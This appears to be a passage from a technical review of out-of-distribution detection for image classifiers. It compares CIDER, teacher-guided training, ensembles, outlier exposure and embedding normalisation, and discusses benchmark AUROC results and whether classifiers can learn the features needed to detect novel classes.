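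$$L_{\mathrm{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top\mu_{y_i}/\tau)}{\sum_c \exp(z_i^\top\mu_c/\tau)}, \qquad L_{\mathrm{disp}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \log\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c'\neq c}\exp(\mu_c^\top\mu_{c'}/\tau)$$

CIDER trains a network with two losses. One pulls each image's embedding towards its class prototype, and the other pushes the prototypes apart. CIDER then detects out-of-distribution images by their distance to the nearest training embeddings, so the fairest comparison is with the nearest-neighbour detector on an ordinary network. The AUROCs come from Zhang and colleagues.

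| Known data | Near: ordinary | Near: CIDER | Far: ordinary | Far: CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.64% | 90.71% | 92.96% | 94.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.18% | 73.10% | 82.40% | 80.49% |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.57% | 80.58% | 93.16% | 90.66% |
| ImageNet-1K | 71.10% | 68.97% | 90.18% | 92.18% |

CIDER never meaningfully improved results on the near-out-of-distribution sets, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered the score by 7 points. Neither term of its loss trains the model to learn features that the known classes don't need. If the model gave a fur seal the same features as a sea lion, pulling sea lion embeddings towards their prototype would pull the fur seal's embedding there too.

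Other training methods also lose their advantage on larger problems. RotPred, which additionally trains the network to recognise how an image has been rotated, reached 92.68% on the near sets for CIFAR-10, 4.7 points above softmax confidence on an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 it scored 3.8 points below softmax confidence, and on ImageNet-1K only half a point above it.

CenterLoss, a training term Ray used to pull each class towards its centre, is a cruder way to tighten clusters. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.1% to 93.4%, but lowered the AUROC from 93.7% to 91.6% on house numbers and from 90.8% to 89.6% on a selection of CIFAR-100 classes. Ray attributes the drop to overly tight clusters, which squeeze the margins between classes and distort the covariance.

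The drop could be due to chance, however. Average AUROC fell by 1.2 points in a comparison of single training runs. Repeated runs of the CenterLoss version had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, so the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. CIDER's drop on CIFAR-100 is better evidence against relying on compact clusters for near-OOD detection, because its scores varied by only 0.4 points between runs.

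### Learning extra features from a teacher

Yang and colleagues try to keep features that the labels don't reward. Their *teacher-guided training* uses a frozen DINOv2 as the teacher and an ordinary classifier as the student. For each training image, the teacher computes an embedding $u(x)$. The method then removes the directions that separate the known classes:

$$u_{\mathrm{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\mathrm{cls}})\,(u(x) - \mu)$$

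Here $\mu$ is the teacher's average embedding and $P_{\mathrm{cls}}$ projects onto the directions spanned by its class averages. What remains describes how images vary within a class, such as their texture or how someone took them. A small extra layer $h$ has to predict this remainder from the student's embedding $z$, and the student's loss becomes

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[1 - \cos(h(z),\, u_{\mathrm{dom}}(x))\big]$$

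where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. After training, one discards the teacher and the extra layer, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

The student's embeddings used more directions. Their effective rank rose from 4.5 to 47 for yoga poses and from 5.2 to 12.1 for colon tissue. The table shows AUROCs for unseen classes of the same kind of image, averaged over eight datasets, with a ResNet-50 as the student.

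| Training | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.4% | 72.2% |
| Supervised contrastive | 60.2% | 72.7% |
| Teacher-guided | 77.6% | 72.9% |

The teacher-guided student beat both the ordinary network and the teacher, which scored 62.3% with Mahalanobis distance. The student seems to combine the teacher's extra features with the class structure from the labels. The gain was only about 1 point when the student was also a DINOv2 model, presumably because it already had most of those features.

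Where accuracy didn't improve, it rarely fell by more than 0.1 points, though it fell by 4.1 points on the yoga poses. An AUROC of 77.6% is still low, and Yang and colleagues call detecting new classes within one domain largely unsolved.

### Asking several networks

Networks that start from different random weights may learn different features. One might recognise cats by their fur and another by their ears, so they could disagree about an unfamiliar animal. *Epistemic uncertainty* measures this disagreement. To compute it, one averages the networks' predictions, takes the entropy of the result, and subtracts the entropy that each network's own prediction has on average.

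Suppose one network gives an image a 90% probability of being a sea lion and another gives it 10%, with the rest going to "dog". The average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69, while each separate prediction has an entropy of 0.33. The difference, 0.37, is the epistemic uncertainty. If both networks give 50%, the average prediction has the same entropy, but the epistemic uncertainty is zero. It is also zero if both give a fur seal a 100% probability of being a sea lion, which may happen when neither has learned to recognise the fur seal's coat.

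Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, even though out-of-distribution inputs can still occur. They showed this with a Bayesian linear layer that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks from fixed ResNet-18 features. With more training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed, and out-of-distribution detection worsened until it was close to that of a single model.

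The demonstration is convincing for a linear layer on fixed features but less so for whole networks. If every known cat has both fur and pointed ears, no number of cat photographs will settle which feature a network should rely on, so networks can still disagree about a furry animal with round ears.

Ensembles help in some tests. The ensemble of dermatology networks scored 3.6 AUROC points higher than a single network on rare diseases. In Ray's comparison, an ensemble of five networks reached 87.8% on the selected CIFAR-100 classes, against 82.7% for a single network. But the ensemble was also 95.3% accurate, against 87.1% for the single network. Averaging alone rarely improves accuracy that much, so the ensemble's members were probably better trained. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computation for each input.

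### Training on outlier examples

*Outlier exposure* gives the network examples of inputs that belong to none of its classes. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\mathrm{in}}}\big[-\log P(y \mid x)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\mathrm{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(k \mid x')\Big]$$

where $D_{\mathrm{in}}$ is the known data, $D_{\mathrm{out}}$ the outlier set, $K$ the number of classes and $\alpha$ the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes.

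Suppose an outlier has the logits 5, 2 and 1 for sea lion, otter and beaver. Its outlier loss is 2.40, compared with a minimum of $\log 3 = 1.10$. The gradient for each logit is $P(k \mid x') - 1/K$, or 0.60, −0.29 and −0.32. Training therefore lowers the sea lion logit and raises the other two. If the outlier is a fur seal, the network must find a feature that distinguishes fur seals from sea lions to do this without worsening its predictions for real sea lions. Outlier exposure therefore addresses both the missing feature and the unwarranted confidence, at least for animals like those in the outlier set.

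The benchmark gains on small images are large. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with outliers from ImageNet classes that don't appear in any test set.

| Known data | Near: softmax confidence | Near: outlier exposure | Far: softmax confidence | Far: outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 94.82% | 90.73% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 88.30% | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 84.84% | 90.13% | 89.02% |

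The CIFAR-100 result needs caution because the pictures in Tiny ImageNet, one of its two near sets, look much like the outliers, even though the classes differ. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high score to this similarity. The 88.30% average could mean 100% on Tiny ImageNet and only 76.6% on CIFAR-10, the other near set. When CIFAR-10 is the known data, the same calculation gives at least 89.6% on each near set, so the benefit is less likely to come from Tiny ImageNet alone.

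On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure used the other 800 ImageNet classes as outliers. Many SSB-hard images show one of those classes, which should have favoured the method. It still gained only 1.5 points on the near sets and lost 1.1 on the far sets. RegMixup, which trains on blends of known images and uses no outliers, gained 0.8 points on the near sets and 0.7 on the far sets. It also raised accuracy from 86.4% to 87.3%, while outlier exposure lowered it to 85.8%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test outlier exposure on the full ImageNet because they could hardly find outliers that don't overlap with the test sets.

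Training with outliers reduces accuracy more when known classes look different from usual. Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 training with the same outliers and tested the classifier on corrupted images and on pictures of the same classes from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10% across these tests. Detection improved for most new classes, but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers.

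They also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but Zhang and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.4 points with the same kind of network and outliers. The harm under covariate shift is therefore the greater concern.

The choice of outliers may explain part of that harm. STL-10, much of CINIC-10 and the outlier set all consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, so the network may have learned to treat the look of such photographs as a sign that none of its classes is present. This can't explain the loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Training with outliers from several unrelated sources would show how much of the harm comes from the look that the ImageNet photographs share.

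### A class for everything else

A more direct approach is to add a "none of these" class and train it on outliers. The probabilities of the known classes then no longer have to sum to one. But the extra class has its own weight vector, which can only represent features that its training examples share.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "none of these" class. When they tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes, it correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. This happened because the extra class had no furry animals in training, and a hamster shares more features with a porcupine than with a cup or a skyscraper.

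The experiment used two known classes and two outlier classes, which made failure likely. Training on a broader set of outliers can help a model detect new classes in the same field, as the extra classes for rare skin conditions did in the dermatology study. This approach suits a clinic that can collect examples of the diseases it expects to see. It is harder to apply to a self-driving car because, as Li and colleagues point out, each unfamiliar object may be different from the last.

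### Is a classifier the wrong tool?

Li and colleagues conclude from these failures that out-of-distribution detection with a classifier trained only on known classes is "a wholly misspecified enterprise, with no easy fix". Such a classifier learns what separates its classes, whereas detection requires determining whether an input belongs to any of them. In their view, better scores, larger networks and outlier exposure do not remove this mismatch.

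Müller and Hein, by contrast, improved detection without retraining any of their 44 networks. Scaling the embeddings to length one lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average miss rate on NINCO by 11 points. On 30 of the networks, the new score had the best average result over five outside datasets of all the scores compared. On CIFAR-100, the scaling lowered the average miss rate over eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%.

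The dogs that were embedded among cats, or that a network confidently classified as trucks, show that training on known classes can't guarantee features for detecting new ones. Better average scores can't refute that. But detectors can still be useful without that guarantee, and a few chosen classes don't show how often the features are missing in practice. Li and colleagues' own measurements suggest that much of the error on ImageNet comes from features that are present but poorly used.

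Müller and Hein's gains confirm that a substantial part of the error came from the score. They don't show that better scores can remove the rest. The miss rates of ConvNeXtV2-L on NINCO show how much the training contributes:

| Training | Plain Mahalanobis distance | Embeddings scaled to length one |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K only | 53.8% | 43.0% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 34.6% | 18.4% |

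Scaling lowers the miss rate by 11 to 16 points, and pretraining by 19 to 25. The record of 18.4% therefore depends on a network that had learned far more distinctions than the thousand known classes require. This fits the diagnosis of Li and colleagues, who recommend extensive pretraining over many classes as a useful but incomplete remedy.

The main disagreement is about how much of the remaining error a better score could remove. This can't be settled with benchmark averages. One would have to train a flexible probe on each of the hardest pairs of lookalikes and compare it with the best detector on the same embeddings. A better score could help with pairs that the probe separates but the detector misses, while the network itself has to change if even a well-trained probe fails.
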